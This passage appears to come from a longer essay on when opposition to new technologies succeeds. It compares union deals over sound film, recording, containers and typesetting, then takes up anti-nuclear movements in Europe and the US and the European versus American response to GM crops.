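The national musicians' union taxed its members 2 percent to pay for advertisements meant to persuade audiences, one of which showed a robot plucking a harp while a dog howled. TIME's *Music* reported that the advertisement ran in some 600 newspapers and that the union's president by then estimated 10,000 musicians were out of work. In 1930 the union asked readers to join a Music Defense League and announced 1,785,229 members in sixty days, a figure quoted in Black Gate's *A Robot Has No Soul* (2018). But joining only meant mailing in a form, and weekly movie attendance rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930.

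The union's New York local picketed theaters in 1936 and 1937 and asked the national convention to support a ban on recording. The convention refused, and the local gave up that July.

Five years later a new national president, James Petrillo, tried the ban. The record companies' licenses to hire union members expired at the end of July 1942, and Petrillo refused to renew them. Members went on playing live and on the radio but stopped making commercial records. Decca settled in September 1943. Columbia and RCA Victor held out until November 1944. By then the union had defied the National War Labor Board and an appeal from President Roosevelt. The companies agreed to pay a royalty on each record into a union fund, which hired musicians to give free public concerts.

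Recorded music was much more entrenched in 1942 than sound film had been in 1927, but the musicians were in a stronger position. A theater with a soundtrack didn't need an orchestra, so musicians who walked out saved the owner money. A record company needed musicians for every new record, and most professional players belonged to the union. The union also faced three big companies instead of thousands of theaters. The companies got by for a while with stockpiled recordings and singers, who were outside the union and could record with choirs. But Decca, unlike its two main rivals, had no sister radio network to support it, and once it settled, it could make new records while they could not.

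The union had also moved from trying to stop the technology to seeking terms for its use. Petrillo was asking for a share of the money from recording, which the companies could pay and still make a profit.

The musicians were not necessarily right to wait. In 1928, film studios needed musicians to record soundtracks and many theater orchestras still existed, but the union appealed to audiences instead of calling a recording strike. Nobody knows what a strike would have won. The fund of the 1940s created some paid work but did not bring back the theater jobs. In 1947 Congress barred employers from paying into funds that unions alone controlled, and the union needed a second recording ban, in 1948, to get payments resumed through an independent trustee.

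### The dockworkers' price

The West Coast dockworkers bargained before the biggest change arrived. IBEW Local 1245's *Longshoremen in 1960 found a way to defend themselves in an industry* (2017) recounts how their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), grew out of a long and bloody strike in 1934. The union then won rules that kept more men at work, including limits on load size and minimum gang sizes. In 1957, after studying where shipping was heading, its leaders decided to let employers buy out these rules.

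Mechanization was already well under way. According to Waterfront Action, unloading a ship of bagged sugar took 6,650 hours of labor, and bulk handling had cut this to 1,000 after its introduction in 1942. But containers had only just reached the West Coast, where regular service to Hawaii began in 1958. They would eventually cut the work on a ship from 11,088 hours to about 850.

In the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), the union gave up these restrictions and accepted new machinery without limit. In return, employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed wages. The historian Peter Cole, interviewed for Marketplace's *Port unions have long bargained over disruptive innovations* (2022), describes "an iron-clad promise that not a single worker would be fired".

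The union may have settled for too little. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* reports that trade boomed in the early 1960s, partly because of the Vietnam War, and that the fund still held $13 million when the contract ended in 1966. The union paid the money out as $1,200 bonuses to 10,000 full-time longshoremen. The next contract dropped the guarantee of 35 hours' pay a week, just before most of the work shifted to containers. In 1971 the dockworkers held their first coastwide strike since 1948, partly over who would handle containers.

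The dockworkers had the most power over containers before anyone knew how much labor containers would save, so they could not know how much to charge for accepting them. Collingridge's dilemma implies this disadvantage of acting early.

Dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts fought containers much harder, and they also won money. Their union eventually secured a guaranteed annual income for members who lost hours, and in 2005 New York longshoremen were still receiving payments from a tax on containers. Unions could therefore win compensation without accepting the machines early. Both unions could stop ships from loading, which may have mattered more than their willingness to compromise.

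### Lifetime jobs in a disappearing trade

Hobsbawm notes that from the mid-19th century unions increasingly tried to "capture" new machines for their members instead of keeping them out. Printers did this successfully with the Linotype, which cast whole lines of type in metal. When newspapers adopted it, the printers' union insisted that its own members operate it. By the 1960s New York's printers could shut down the city's papers, and they did so for 114 days in 1962 and 1963. They won, among other things, a common expiration date for the newspaper unions' contracts, which made it harder for publishers to settle with one union at the others' expense.

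Computer typesetting was harder for printers to control because once a reporter had typed a story, a computer could prepare it for printing without anyone setting it again. Papers elsewhere were already using the technology when the New York local, led by Bertram Powers, settled with the *Times* and the *Daily News* in 1974. The contract ran for about a decade and let the publishers automate their composing rooms as they liked. In exchange, the publishers guaranteed about 1,800 printers jobs until they retired. The *Times* set its last pages in hot metal in July 1978. In 1986 the national union, founded in 1852, voted to merge into a union of communications workers.

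A simple example shows why a publisher might accept such a deal. Suppose that a paper employs 1,000 printers and will need only 200 once it has computers. It promises to lay nobody off but stops hiring, and 50 printers leave each year. The paper pays for 800 surplus printers in the first year, 750 in the second and so on, until it reaches 200 after 16 years:

800 + 750 + … + 50 = 6,800 years of unneeded wages

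Under the job guarantee, the newspaper would eventually eliminate 800 jobs without layoffs. If the union could instead keep the computers out, the newspaper would pay for 800 surplus printers every year. Ignoring interest and the cost of a strike, the guarantee would cost the newspaper less if the union could hold out for more than eight and a half years.

### What made late action pay

The recording musicians, the dockworkers and the printers all controlled a bottleneck, a step in production that their employers could not quickly do without. The theater musicians had a national union and plenty of money, but they lost their bottleneck once films came with sound. A standing organization is therefore not enough. Workers who control a bottleneck need to act before their employer can manage without them, and that point may come months or decades after a machine arrives.

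Union contracts helped workers because they expired every few years, and each renewal was a new chance to bargain, whereas a permit for a power plant is usually granted only once. Members also know from the expiration date when to stop work, so nobody has to go first. Hollywood's writers went on strike when their contract expired in 2023.

These are a few well-known cases, and most of the unions involved were unusually strong. They show that workers can gain even when they act late, but not how often this happens.

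### The people who came later

Critics of such settlements say the unions sold jobs that were not theirs to sell. In the printing example, the 800 people the paper would otherwise have hired lost a well-paid career. They had no vote on the contract, and most never knew they had lost anything. The dock agreement even left out some men who were already working. Labor Arts describes the agreement's guarantee as covering the "then-current work force", but longshoremen with second-class registration, who worked the same docks, had no share in the fund.

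Defenders of the deals reply that the workers could not have stopped the machines, so refusing would have meant losing the jobs and getting nothing. This is persuasive for the printers. If they had refused, New York's papers would have had to compete with television and suburban papers while paying for a process that others had abandoned. Four of the city's seven big dailies had already closed since the strike of 1962. The argument is less persuasive for the dockworkers, who controlled every major port on the coast while containers were still rare. They probably could not have kept containers out forever, since shippers could have moved some cargo through other ports, but they might have delayed them or won more in return for accepting them.

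Even if the unions could not have stopped the machines, they could have asked for terms that covered workers who joined later. The musicians' royalties rose with record sales and paid for concerts by players who had never worked in a theater. The New York container tax also lasted for decades, although it went to longshoremen who had supposedly lost work. A payment tied to the use of a machine can go to people who join the trade later, whereas a job guarantee ends when its last holder retires.

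## Why did opposition to nuclear power grow after reactors were ordered, and what could it still change?

People who live near a planned reactor can object at a hearing, sue, vote or hold a sit-in at the building site, but they have no labor to withhold or contract up for renewal. Many people in Western Europe and the United States used these forms of opposition in the 1970s, but by then governments had promoted nuclear power for about twenty years, and American utilities had placed most of their reactor orders.

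| Year | Reactors | Opposition and accidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1971 | U.S. utilities are ordering heavily | 15,000 people rally against a planned French plant |
| 1974 | U.S. orders reach a total of 231; France announces a huge program | Local groups fight sites on both banks of the Rhine |
| 1975 | Work starts at Wyhl, West Germany | Protesters occupy the site for most of the year |
| 1976 | Work starts at Brokdorf, West Germany, and Seabrook, New Hampshire | Crowds break through police barriers at Brokdorf |
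| 1977 | U.S. utilities place their last orders of the century | Police arrest over 1,400 people at Seabrook; at least 40,000 protest at Malville, France |
| 1978 | Austria finishes its Zwentendorf plant | Austrians vote not to open it |
| 1979 | Dozens of U.S. reactors are under construction | Three Mile Island accident, March |
| 1986 | Brokdorf starts operating | Chernobyl disaster, April |
| 1990 | Seabrook starts operating, with one reactor instead of two | |

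### Why people objected when they did

In the 1960s opponents had few allies. Kolb reports in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, which compares 18 industrialized democracies before Chernobyl, that every political party supported nuclear energy in its early days. A national program also gave most people no reason to expect a reactor near them.

Opposition grew when governments named sites. In 1974 the Dutch government called for three new plants, and two years later it listed twelve possible locations. Before the list came out, residents of almost any town could assume that the plants would go elsewhere. Afterward, each listed town had about one chance in four of getting a reactor. Protest broke out in the listed municipalities and spread well beyond them.

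Not every community objected. Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, notes that case studies had found reliable predictors of early local protest, including whether the site already had industrial polluters, how the countryside was settled, whether the community would receive payments, and how secretively local leaders made the decision. Some opponents acted early enough to stop a plant. At Cayuga Lake, New York, residents and scientists objected in the late 1960s to the warm water that a proposed plant would discharge, and the utility shelved the project.

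Utilities had placed the great majority of their reactor orders by 1974, before mass protest began. Adair (2001), in *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power*, credits the Clamshell Alliance, which formed in 1976 to oppose Seabrook, with starting the American protest movement.

### American orders stopped before Three Mile Island

American utilities ordered 231 nuclear plants through 1974, 15 more from 1975 through 1977, and none after that (Delmas and Heiman, 2001, *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries*). The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 therefore can't explain why orders collapsed, though it may help explain why they did not recover.

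Utilities also canceled 134 units between 1970 and 1989, more than half of the capacity they had ordered, after spending over $15 billion on them. Delmas and Heiman report general agreement that high construction costs and weak demand for electricity contributed to the decline. They ask whether opposition helped cause the high costs.

Kolb argues that opposition made nuclear power more expensive. Lawsuits held up construction, and officials took longer over permits so that they would withstand challenges. Stricter safety standards in the 1970s doubled the materials, equipment and labor needed for each unit of nuclear capacity and tripled the engineering work. A 1981 German study estimated that, without court-ordered delays and changes in safety requirements, nuclear electricity would have cost 6.1 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour instead of 14.7. The difference of 8.6 pfennigs is an upper limit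 on what the protesters added to the cost, since regulators would presumably have tightened some of the rules anyway.

Delay also gave utilities time to find out that they didn't need the power. In the earlier example of a plant that costs 100 to build and is worth 120 to its owners, suppose that demand grows more slowly than expected and the plant's value falls to 50. An owner who has already spent an amount *s* must spend 100 − *s* more to finish, so canceling is better whenever

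100 − *s* > 50, or *s* < 50

Suppose a plant costs 100 to build, and a fall in demand reduces its value to 50. If the owner has built on schedule and already spent 70, it makes sense to spend the last 30 and finish. If lawsuits have held spending to 30, finishing would cost another 70, so the owner cancels. Neither the lawsuits nor the fall in demand would have stopped this plant alone, so there may be no good way to divide the cancellations between economics and protest. Opponents were most successful where they delayed plants that were about to become bad investments.

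### Kitschelt's theory

Costs and demand changed in every industrialized country after the 1973 oil crisis, yet France kept building reactors while the United States and West Germany largely stopped starting new ones. Kitschelt looked for the reason in political institutions, comparing four democracies on two features that *Political Process Approach* (Honda, 1997) describes in detail.

The first is how open a political system is to new demands. Systems are more open if they have many parties, a legislature independent of the executive, interest groups that compete freely for influence, and workable ways of forming a coalition behind a new demand. The second is how well the state can carry out its policies. It does this better when administration is centralized, the government has strong control over the economy, and courts are less independent.

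Kitschelt then predicted how movements would behave and what they would gain. He distinguished procedural gains, such as a seat at a hearing, from substantive gains, meaning changes in policy. He also considered whether frustrated movements would try to change the political system itself, for example by founding a green party.

| | Open to new demands | Closed to new demands |
| --- | --- | --- |
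| **Strong capacity** | Sweden: opponents work through normal channels and win both access and new policies | France: opponents turn to confrontation, win little, and press for a different system |
| **Weak capacity** | United States: opponents work through normal channels and win access, but policy stalls | West Germany: opponents turn to confrontation and win little access, but policy stalls; they press for a different system |

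The stalled policies in the bottom row are the most relevant to timing, because a stalemate benefits opponents who only want to prevent something, even if they mobilize after the government has approved its program.

Kitschelt considered the rival explanation that France's weak energy industry needed government protection, whereas America's strong oil companies did not. He replied that West Germany and Sweden also had weak energy industries, but both retreated from an all-out commitment to nuclear power.

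### France and West Germany

France and West Germany illustrate the theory best because the French movement started earlier. It was the first to flourish in Europe, and German groups across the Rhine took it as a model in the early 1970s. French demonstrations began before the government announced its great nuclear expansion in 1974. France still ended up with more reactors than West Germany, so early action was not enough.

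French opponents had trouble finding anyone who could overrule the government. Boyle (1998), in *Political Frames and Legal Activity*, found considerable antinuclear litigation in France as well as in West Germany and the United States, so Delmas and Heiman seem to be wrong in assuming that French opponents rarely sued. Between 1975 and 1981 French groups challenged more than fourteen planned plants in court, and judges dismissed or rejected nearly all of the suits. France had no atomic energy law setting out safety principles, so opponents could usually argue only that officials had broken licensing procedure. The movement lost much of its public credibility when a 1977 demonstration at Malville, the site of an experimental reactor, ended in violence. In 1981 the new Socialist president, François Mitterrand, canceled a plant at Plogoff in Brittany but kept most of the program.

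At Wyhl, in southwestern Germany, a few hundred people occupied the building site of a nuclear plant in early 1975. Police removed them, but several thousand people occupied it again a few days later. In March a court in Freiburg doubted that a delay would cause an electricity shortage, so it withdrew the order that had let construction go ahead during a lawsuit, and the plant was never built.

At Brokdorf in 1976, the authorities tried to avoid a repeat by announcing the construction permit only after the company had moved in equipment overnight and police had blocked access to the site. This enraged people, and two weeks later 10,000 demonstrators arrived. In 1977 courts suspended work at Brokdorf and three other plants. West Germany issued no reactor construction licenses from July 1977 to July 1982, partly because governments had made new licenses depend on a plan for radioactive waste.

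Despite these victories, Brokdorf eventually opened, as did most projects started before 1975. Kitschelt pointed out in 1986 that no appeals court in West Germany or the United States had permanently revoked a reactor's license. The German plant at Mülheim-Kärlich later became an exception when courts invalidated its construction permit after it had run briefly.

### Divided politicians gave courts more room

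The institutions Kitschelt describes change slowly, so they cannot explain why the American system supported reactors in 1965 but obstructed them in 1975. Delmas and Heiman offer a model that can explain this reversal.

Suppose policy is rated from 0 (friendliest to the industry) to 10 (most hostile). Congress will overturn any policy outside the range it tolerates, so judges who want a stricter policy can push only as far as the edge of that range. If Congress tolerates anything from 1 to 3 and the judges want 8, policy ends up at 3. Now suppose Congress becomes more skeptical and more divided, so that it tolerates anything from 3 to 7. The same judges, who still want 8, can now move policy to 7.

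Delmas and Heiman date this shift to about 1971, the year of the Calvert Cliffs ruling on environmental reviews, and say that judges also became less friendly to the industry. French courts had no such freedom because the president, the ministries and a disciplined parliamentary majority agreed with one another.

The court in the Brokdorf case had to decide whether immediate construction was in the public interest, and it asked how it could do so when politicians had given contradictory answers. Until the mid-1970s, German parties had agreed on nuclear power, and courts had rejected the scattered lawsuits against it.

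### Testing the theory on more countries

Four countries are too few to test a theory with two dimensions, since each combination has only one example. Kolb's study of 18 countries allows a better test. He counted the reactors each country had planned, started or opened, and worked out what share opponents had stopped or closed before Chernobyl. If a country planned 20 reactors and opponents prevented 5, the share is 25 percent. This required him to judge what would have happened without protest, but he argues that simpler measures are worse. For example, Switzerland got 37 percent of its electricity from nuclear power and Canada only 12 percent, yet the Swiss movement had stopped a far larger share of what its government had planned than the Canadian movement had.

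Political openness made no significant difference across all 18 countries, but it did among the 14 that had already committed themselves to nuclear power. In the other four (Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway), opponents were fighting the introduction of nuclear power, and they won in every case despite fairly closed institutions. Kolb attributes this to sunk costs. A government that has not yet built anything can drop its plans to avoid a fight, but one that has invested heavily will not, so opponents need courts, federal states or referendums to obstruct it.

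This is good evidence that early opponents do better. But Kolb acknowledges that the four countries also had more hostile publics and more divided politicians than most of the others, and that there are too few cases to separate these influences from the advantage of acting early.

Kolb presents his result for the 14 countries as confirming Kitschelt, but the two scholars measured different things. Kitschelt called Sweden open and West Germany closed, while Kolb's index places West Germany among the most open countries and Sweden as relatively closed. This is probably because Kolb counts federalism and strong courts as forms of openness, whereas Kitschelt counted decentralized administration and independent courts as signs of a weak state. Kolb's result therefore gives more support to the part of Kitschelt's theory about states that cannot carry out their plans than to the part about openness.

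Sweden fits poorly with Kitschelt's expectation that opponents there would win new policies. After the Three Mile Island accident, the Swedes held a referendum, and in 1980 parliament decided to close the last reactor by 2010. Most of the country's reactors were still running that year.

Strong movements did not achieve significantly more than weak ones. France's movement was among the strongest but stopped almost nothing, while moderate protest succeeded in Denmark and Norway. Success was most closely associated with divisions among and within political parties. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a chapter from Müller and Thurner's project on Western Europe, similarly concludes that neither critical public opinion nor sizable protest is sufficient to change policy.

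Rucht, in *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles*, compared the United States, France and West Germany and found the concept of political opportunity structure too simplistic to explain the variety of groups and tactics. Political opportunity may also explain a movement's results better than its origins. *Are Protestors Opportunists?*, a survey of protest movements, scores the American antinuclear movement of the early 1970s at zero on all four types of political opportunity it measures. Kolb, in *Protest and Opportunities*, sums up two decades of research after Kitschelt as "some political opportunities matter sometimes".

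### The same disaster in four countries

To find out whether the shock of Chernobyl was enough to make people organize, Koopmans and Duyvendak counted the protests reported in one national newspaper from each of four countries: West Germany, France, Switzerland and the Netherlands. Protest surged in West Germany and rose modestly in Switzerland. France had a few more protests but not many more participants, and protest in the Netherlands did not change.

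Differences in fallout don't explain this. Contamination varied greatly within countries, and some French regions recorded radiation up to 400 times the normal level. In the German town of Kehl, officials told children not to play on the grass, while across the Rhine, around Strasbourg, French officials said that lettuces very similar to those in Kehl were harmless.

West Germans already had a campaign to join when the Chernobyl disaster happened. Less than a month earlier, 80,000 people had demonstrated against a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, and the Social Democrats had opposed the project since 1984. In the Netherlands, the government faced an election and quickly postponed its decision on two new plants, which removed the obvious target for protest. A sudden shock does little unless people have an organization and a decision they can still influence. The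 Dutch case also shows that a lack of protest does not necessarily mean people are content or defeated, since officials there gave way before a protest could build.

Koopmans and Duyvendak then compared public opinion with what had happened to each country's reactor program. In the last two columns, a positive number means that opponents outnumbered supporters.

| | Nuclear share of electricity planned in 1974 | Actual share, 1988 | Net opposition, 1978 | Net opposition, 1987 |
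| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | 68% | 70% | +2 | −3 |
| Belgium | 50% | 66% | +12 | +6 |
| Switzerland | 44% | 37% | −2 | +10 |
| West Germany | 47% | 34% | +11 | +19 |
| United Kingdom | 43% | 19% | −32 | +1 |
| Netherlands | 43% | 5% | +26 | +27 |
| Italy | 43% | 0% | −24 | +46 |
| Denmark | 23% | 0% | −3 | +49 |

(The Swiss opinion figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990.)

They conclude that public opinion followed the success or failure of each country's nuclear program. In 1978 the French were slightly more hostile to nuclear power than the Danes and much more hostile than the Italians, but they came to accept a program they could not change. Where programs stalled, people took this as proof that the technology was a problem. If so, lock-in affects public opinion as well as spending, and a movement that starts late will find fewer supporters each year.

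The French figures fit this argument, but a shift of five points is small. The Danish figures are harder to interpret. Kolb reports that Denmark's prime minister learned of strong public opposition from opinion polls in 1976 and then stopped the nuclear part of his energy program. In this account, opposition came before the policy change, but surveys gave very different levels of Danish opposition, so the order of events depends on which survey one trusts. The 1974 plans are also a poor baseline, because France and Belgium expanded theirs after the oil crisis. British cuts had more to do with trouble inside the industry than with a weak protest movement.

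### What late opponents could still stop

Late opposition could still succeed when the decision went to voters, who were free to ignore the money already spent, which gave owners and officials a reason to continue. Austria's Zwentendorf plant was finished when the governing Social Democrats called a referendum in 1978, expecting to win. Several leaders of the conservative opposition urged a no vote, although their party took no official position. The no side won by 50.47 percent to 49.53, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes, and the reactor never opened.

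An election also helped opponents in Spain. The Socialists had criticized nuclear plans while in opposition and hardened their position after Three Mile Island. They won power in October 1982, and the following year's energy plan kept seven new plants from opening, including five already under construction.

Closing operating reactors was much harder than blocking new ones. The Dutch movement helped block new plants but failed to shut the country's two existing ones. After that defeat in 1981, with only the harder goal left, it largely demobilized. Italy, however, did close its reactors after a referendum in 1987, the year after Chernobyl.

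In Germany, opponents of nuclear power had to work through the political parties. Local activists helped found the Greens, who took votes from the Social Democrats. In 1986 the Social Democrats adopted a plan to give up nuclear power within ten years, but they were out of office. The two parties formed a national government in 1998 and agreed with the utilities in 2000 to limit how long existing reactors could run. In 2010 Angela Merkel's coalition extended those limits by an average of 12 years, then reversed its decision after the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011. *Atomkraft Nein Danke*, a thesis on the decision, notes that Britain, France and the United States responded to the same accident with little more than safety reviews. Germany's last three reactors closed in April 2023, 48 years after the occupation at Wyhl.

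### The price of closing working reactors

Closing a working reactor, unlike cancelling one before it is built, means replacing cheap electricity produced without polluting the air. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate how Germany would have generated electricity without the closures that followed Fukushima. They found that coal and imports replaced most of the lost power, causing about 1,100 deaths a year from extra air pollution and raising carbon dioxide emissions by about 36 million tonnes a year. They put the total cost at roughly $12 billion a year, mostly from the deaths, and judged that this far outweighed the reduced risk of an accident and the savings on waste.

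Defenders of the phase-out reply that the comparison leaves out politics. The coalition that agreed to close the reactors also passed the law that funded Germany's expansion of wind and solar power, and defenders doubt that one would have happened without the other. Germany generated roughly half as much electricity from coal in 2023 as in 2011. But keeping the reactors open could have replaced even more coal, so this defense works only if renewable power would have grown much more slowly without the closures, which is possible but very hard to test.

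### How long the victories lasted

Zwentendorf never opened, and Denmark still has no nuclear power plants. Elsewhere, governments have begun to reverse decisions that took opponents decades to win. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, and Italy's government has proposed a return to nuclear power. Sweden has dropped its old limits and is planning new reactors. Japan, which shut down all its reactors after Fukushima, had restarted 14 by the end of 2025, and in January 2026 the Fukushima plant's owner restarted one at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa.

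New construction has also resumed in places. Two reactors that a utility ordered in 2008 opened in Georgia in 2023 and 2024. The Czech Republic ordered two from South Korea in June 2025, and Britain approved financing for another large plant a month later. The owner of Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor, which closed in 2019 because it was losing money, agreed in 2024 to reopen it and sell the power to Microsoft.

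The American plants that utilities canceled in the 1970s and 1980s have mostly stayed canceled, because reviving one would mean paying for nearly all of it again. Belgium could reverse its phase-out partly because some of its reactors were still running. A reversal would be much harder in Germany, where operators began dismantling their plants soon after closing them.

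## Why was opposition to genetically modified crops in time in Europe and late in the United States?

A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant into which scientists have inserted genes, often from another species, to give it a trait that ordinary breeding would not easily produce. Most early GM crops either survived a weedkiller or killed insects that ate them. American farmers began planting them on a large scale in 1996, and exporters shipped part of that year's harvest to Europe. Within about three years, European supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products, and governments there had stopped approving new GM crops. By then, American farmers were growing GM soybeans on more than half of their soybean land.

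The product was the same in Europe and the United States, and many of the campaigners knew one another. Comparing the two places is therefore a better test of how timing affected the outcome than comparing different technologies, such as reactors and looms.

### Critics without a product

Opposition to genetic engineering began almost as soon as the technique existed, whereas opposition to nuclear power grew about twenty years after governments began promoting it. *Ideas, thinkers, and social networks* (Schurman and Munro, 2006) traces the opposition to genetic engineering to American scientists and citizens who organized public debates roughly a year after two California biologists developed gene splicing in 1973. Many of these people had opposed the Vietnam War or nuclear power. Terri Goldberg, who ran an early group, the Council for Responsible Genetics, recalled in 2004 that they regretted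 not having questioned nuclear power and the chemical industry "when we would have had an influence".

For the next two decades the critics mostly read, wrote and argued. In 1987 nearly forty people from 22 countries met at Bogève, in France, and agreed on a position. In 1990 an American working group published a report against herbicide-tolerant crops, six years before farmers could buy herbicide-tolerant soybeans. The critics also filed lawsuits, but they won no lasting victories and attracted few followers. Schurman and Munro list three American groups with staff working on the issue in the 1970s, 14 in the 1980s and nearly 30 after that.

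Olson's theory would not have predicted even this much opposition, since none of the critics stood to lose much money. Schurman and Munro attribute their persistence to moral outrage, particularly after the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that companies could patent living microorganisms. The critics resemble the campaigners in Wilson's entrepreneurial politics, who act for a public that is not yet paying attention.

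Schurman and Munro argue that the mass movement of the 1990s would not have happened without this groundwork. They may be right, but the groundwork can't explain why Europe and the United States diverged, because the American network was older than the European one but achieved less.

### Rules written before there was anything to sell

Europe and the United States each settled their basic rules while GM food was still in the laboratory. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, a paper for a Council on Foreign Relations workshop, describes how a White House working group decided in the mid-1980s that existing American laws were sufficient. Regulators would judge the finished product regardless of how it was made. The Food and Drug Administration therefore cleared a slow-softening tomato in 1994, the first GM food on sale in the country, without requiring a label that said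 how it was made.

By contrast, a 1990 European Community directive made genetic modification itself the reason for a review. It also gave every member state the right to object before a company could sell a GM product.

American critics of genetic engineering influenced European politics. In 1986 Benny Haerlin, a German Green in the European Parliament, visited Washington and met Jeremy Rifkin, the best known of these critics. Haerlin took up the issue in Brussels and later hired one of Rifkin's colleagues to advise the German Greens on it.

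The directive required each new crop to pass a decision point at which any of fifteen governments could object. This requirement stopped nothing by itself, but it was still in place when opposition grew, so European opponents could use it to contest new crops. American opponents had no such step.

### From a cattle disease to the supermarket shelf

The British government told the public for years that beef was safe, then announced in March 1996 that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow" disease. The scandal gave Europeans a reason to doubt officials who called a food safe, although it had nothing to do with genetic engineering.

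Shoppers did not turn against GM food at once. Mohorčich (2018) reports in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us about the Adoption* that a GM tomato paste outsold all its competitors in Britain that same summer, in cans prominently labeled as containing genetically altered tomatoes.

The genetically modified soybeans that arrived from the United States a few months later had no label, and exporters had mixed them with ordinary ones. The EU had already approved the modified soybeans for import, so opponents were too late to stop the approval. But few Europeans had yet eaten the new soy, and food companies could still refuse to buy it.

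In 1996 Greenpeace opened an international campaign aimed at food companies, with fifteen full-time staff under Haerlin. It began by blockading ports where genetically modified (GM) soybeans were landing. The German arm of Unilever canceled an order for 650,000 metric tons of soybeans unless sellers could guarantee that none were GM. In 1998 Iceland, a British frozen-food chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, announced that it would make food without GM soy. By 1999 every British supermarket chain had promised to remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products, according to *Farm inputs under pressure from the European food industry* (Levidow and Bijman, 2002).

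Levidow and Bijman explain that own-brand food made supermarkets vulnerable, because a shop that puts its name on a product takes more of the blame for what is in it. An invented example shows how few customers it takes. Suppose a chain earns £10 million a year from own-brand foods that contain soy. The soy costs it £2 million, and guaranteed non-GM soy costs 10 percent more, or £200,000. If 2 percent of the customers for those foods would otherwise go elsewhere, the chain loses

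0.02 × £10 million = £200,000

and it breaks even by switching. Any further defections make the switch profitable. The chain gives up nothing its customers would miss, since the new soybeans made weeding easier for American farmers and did not improve the food. And once a rival has advertised food without GM soy, unhappy customers have somewhere to go.

European shoppers therefore got what they wanted without having to organize. Each could act alone with almost no effort, while campaigners did the organizing and a handful of large chains competed for the same customers. In *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, Schurman treats the structure of the food industry as a main reason the movement succeeded in Western Europe.

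Public opinion alone does not explain why European shops rejected GM ingredients. Mohorčich reproduces surveys in which opposition to GM food rose between 1996 and 1999 from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 51 to 81 percent in Greece. It reached only 30 percent in Spain and 25 percent in the Netherlands. Yet most suppliers of Dutch own-brand products changed their recipes in 1999, and Spanish retailers had adopted a policy against GM ingredients by early 2000. French companies owned all or part of three of Spain's largest chains and brought their policy to Spain.

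The retailers found animal feed much harder to change. About 80 percent of the soybeans that Europe imported from the United States went to livestock, and companies did not have to label meat from animals that ate GM feed. Some British and French suppliers switched to non-GM feed anyway. Most of Europe continued to import GM crops for animals while keeping them out of supermarkets.

### Governments stop approving

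In Europe, approvals of genetically modified crops slowed before they stopped. Mohorčich, drawing on a later book by Schurman and Munro, describes how campaigners identified governments that were already wary, such as Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth sent these countries' regulators research papers and put them in touch with critical scientists. The regulators then asked companies for more data on each application. Many applications contained little data because the companies had not expected trouble, and by 1998 the volume of questions had brought the approval system to a standstill.

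France and Britain had both supported the technology. In June 1997 France was the only country to vote for growing a new insect-resistant corn. As protest grew at home, both governments retreated, and in June 1999 the EU's environment ministers backed a moratorium.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006, its panel found that the EU had operated an undeclared moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003 and had unduly delayed 24 of the 27 products in dispute (WTO, 2006). The Americans and Canadians dated the halt from October 1998. The panel also found that separate national bans lacked proper risk assessments.

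This was a legal defeat, but approvals had already restarted in 2004, and a trade court cannot make supermarkets stock a product. The WTO (2010) recorded that the EU had authorized 34 GM products between the panel's creation and late 2010. Companies mostly wanted these for import, and cultivation in Europe remained rare. In 2015 the EU let member states ban cultivation of an approved GM crop for reasons other than safety, such as land use or economic effects. Seventeen countries and four regions, including Scotland, opted out that year. Farmers in Europe still grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant corn, mostly in Spain.

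American officials often suspected that the real motive for Europe's restrictions was to protect its farmers from competition. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* finds little support for this. Europe grew only 6 to 12 percent of the soybeans it used, so it had few soybean growers to protect, and the restrictions raised feed prices for livestock farmers. France's main farmers' union had wanted to grow the insect-resistant corn.

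### A settled market in the United States

Meanwhile, American farmers adopted the crops. The table uses U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA) surveys reported in the Economic Research Service's *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States*, its earlier report *Adoption of Bioengineered Crops*, and a short note, *Genetically engineered soybean, cotton, and corn seeds have become widely adopted*.

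| Year | Share of U.S. soybean land with herbicide-tolerant seed | Share of U.S. corn land with insect-resistant seed | Meanwhile in Europe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1996 | 7% | Not given | First GM soybeans arrive |
| 1997 | 17% | 8% | EU requires labels on GM soy and corn |
| 1999 | 56% | 26% | Ministers back a moratorium |
| 2001 | 68% | 19% | Approvals still halted |
| 2014 | 94% | Not given | One GM crop in the fields |
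| 2025 | 96% | 87% | Negotiators agree on rules for gene-edited plants |

(The early surveys used different methods and counted a few conventionally bred varieties. Another estimate puts the GM share of the 1996 soybean harvest at only 2 percent.)

In 1996, European buyers who wanted non-GM soybeans could choose from at least 93 percent of the American crop. That share fell to 44 percent by 1999 and 6 percent by 2014. In 1999, an experiment suggesting that pollen from GM corn could kill monarch butterflies drew wide attention in the United States. By then, perhaps 60 percent of the food in American grocery stores contained GM ingredients, but only a third of Americans knew that stores sold any GM food, and fewer than 3 percent knew about GM soybeans. Europeans heard about GM food as it arrived, while American campaigners had to tell people that they had been eating it for years, which made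 it harder to persuade them that it was dangerous.

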